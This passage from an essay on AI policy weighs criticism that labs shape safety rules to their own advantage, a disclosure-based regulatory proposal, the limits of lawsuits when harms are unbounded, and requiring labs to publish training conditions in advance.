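Some critics think the labs have too much influence over the rules. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, believes many people at the labs sincerely worry about safety, but he warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel" that decides which risks are acceptable and who may compete. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American labs are calling for a slowdown just as cheaper Chinese models undercut them.

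The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies to some conditions more than others. A limit on capability stops the leading lab first and lets its competitors catch up. An expensive safety test, however, favors a rich company, which can pay for it more easily than a new one. Public funding for the tests would reduce that advantage, and a body with no stake in any lab could make the final decision.

Critics of regulation worry more about the government. Fist and colleagues want to avoid creating a regulator that somebody could misuse, or rules that punish the more cautious labs. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal from October 2025, would leave development unregulated. Large developers would have to disclose how they test for and reduce serious risks, and people who were harmed could sue under existing law. Its author asks politicians to hold back for a few years while everyone learns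 what AI is.

Lawsuits work best when the victim can still sue and the company can pay. Zvi would accept some of the damage that OpenAI's experiments might do to outsiders if OpenAI could afford to compensate them and did so, but he considers it a different situation if the damage has no limit. A lab that expects to pay for a \$10 million break-in has a reason to prevent it, but the threat of a lawsuit adds little incentive when the possible damage is many times what the company is worth.

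Disclosure could still make voluntary conditions more useful. A law could let each lab choose its own condition but require it to publish that condition before a training run and report afterwards whether the condition was met. Under such a law, Anthropic would have had to say in November what it needed to see by January. But a lab could admit that it had missed its condition and start training anyway, unless someone had the power to block the run.
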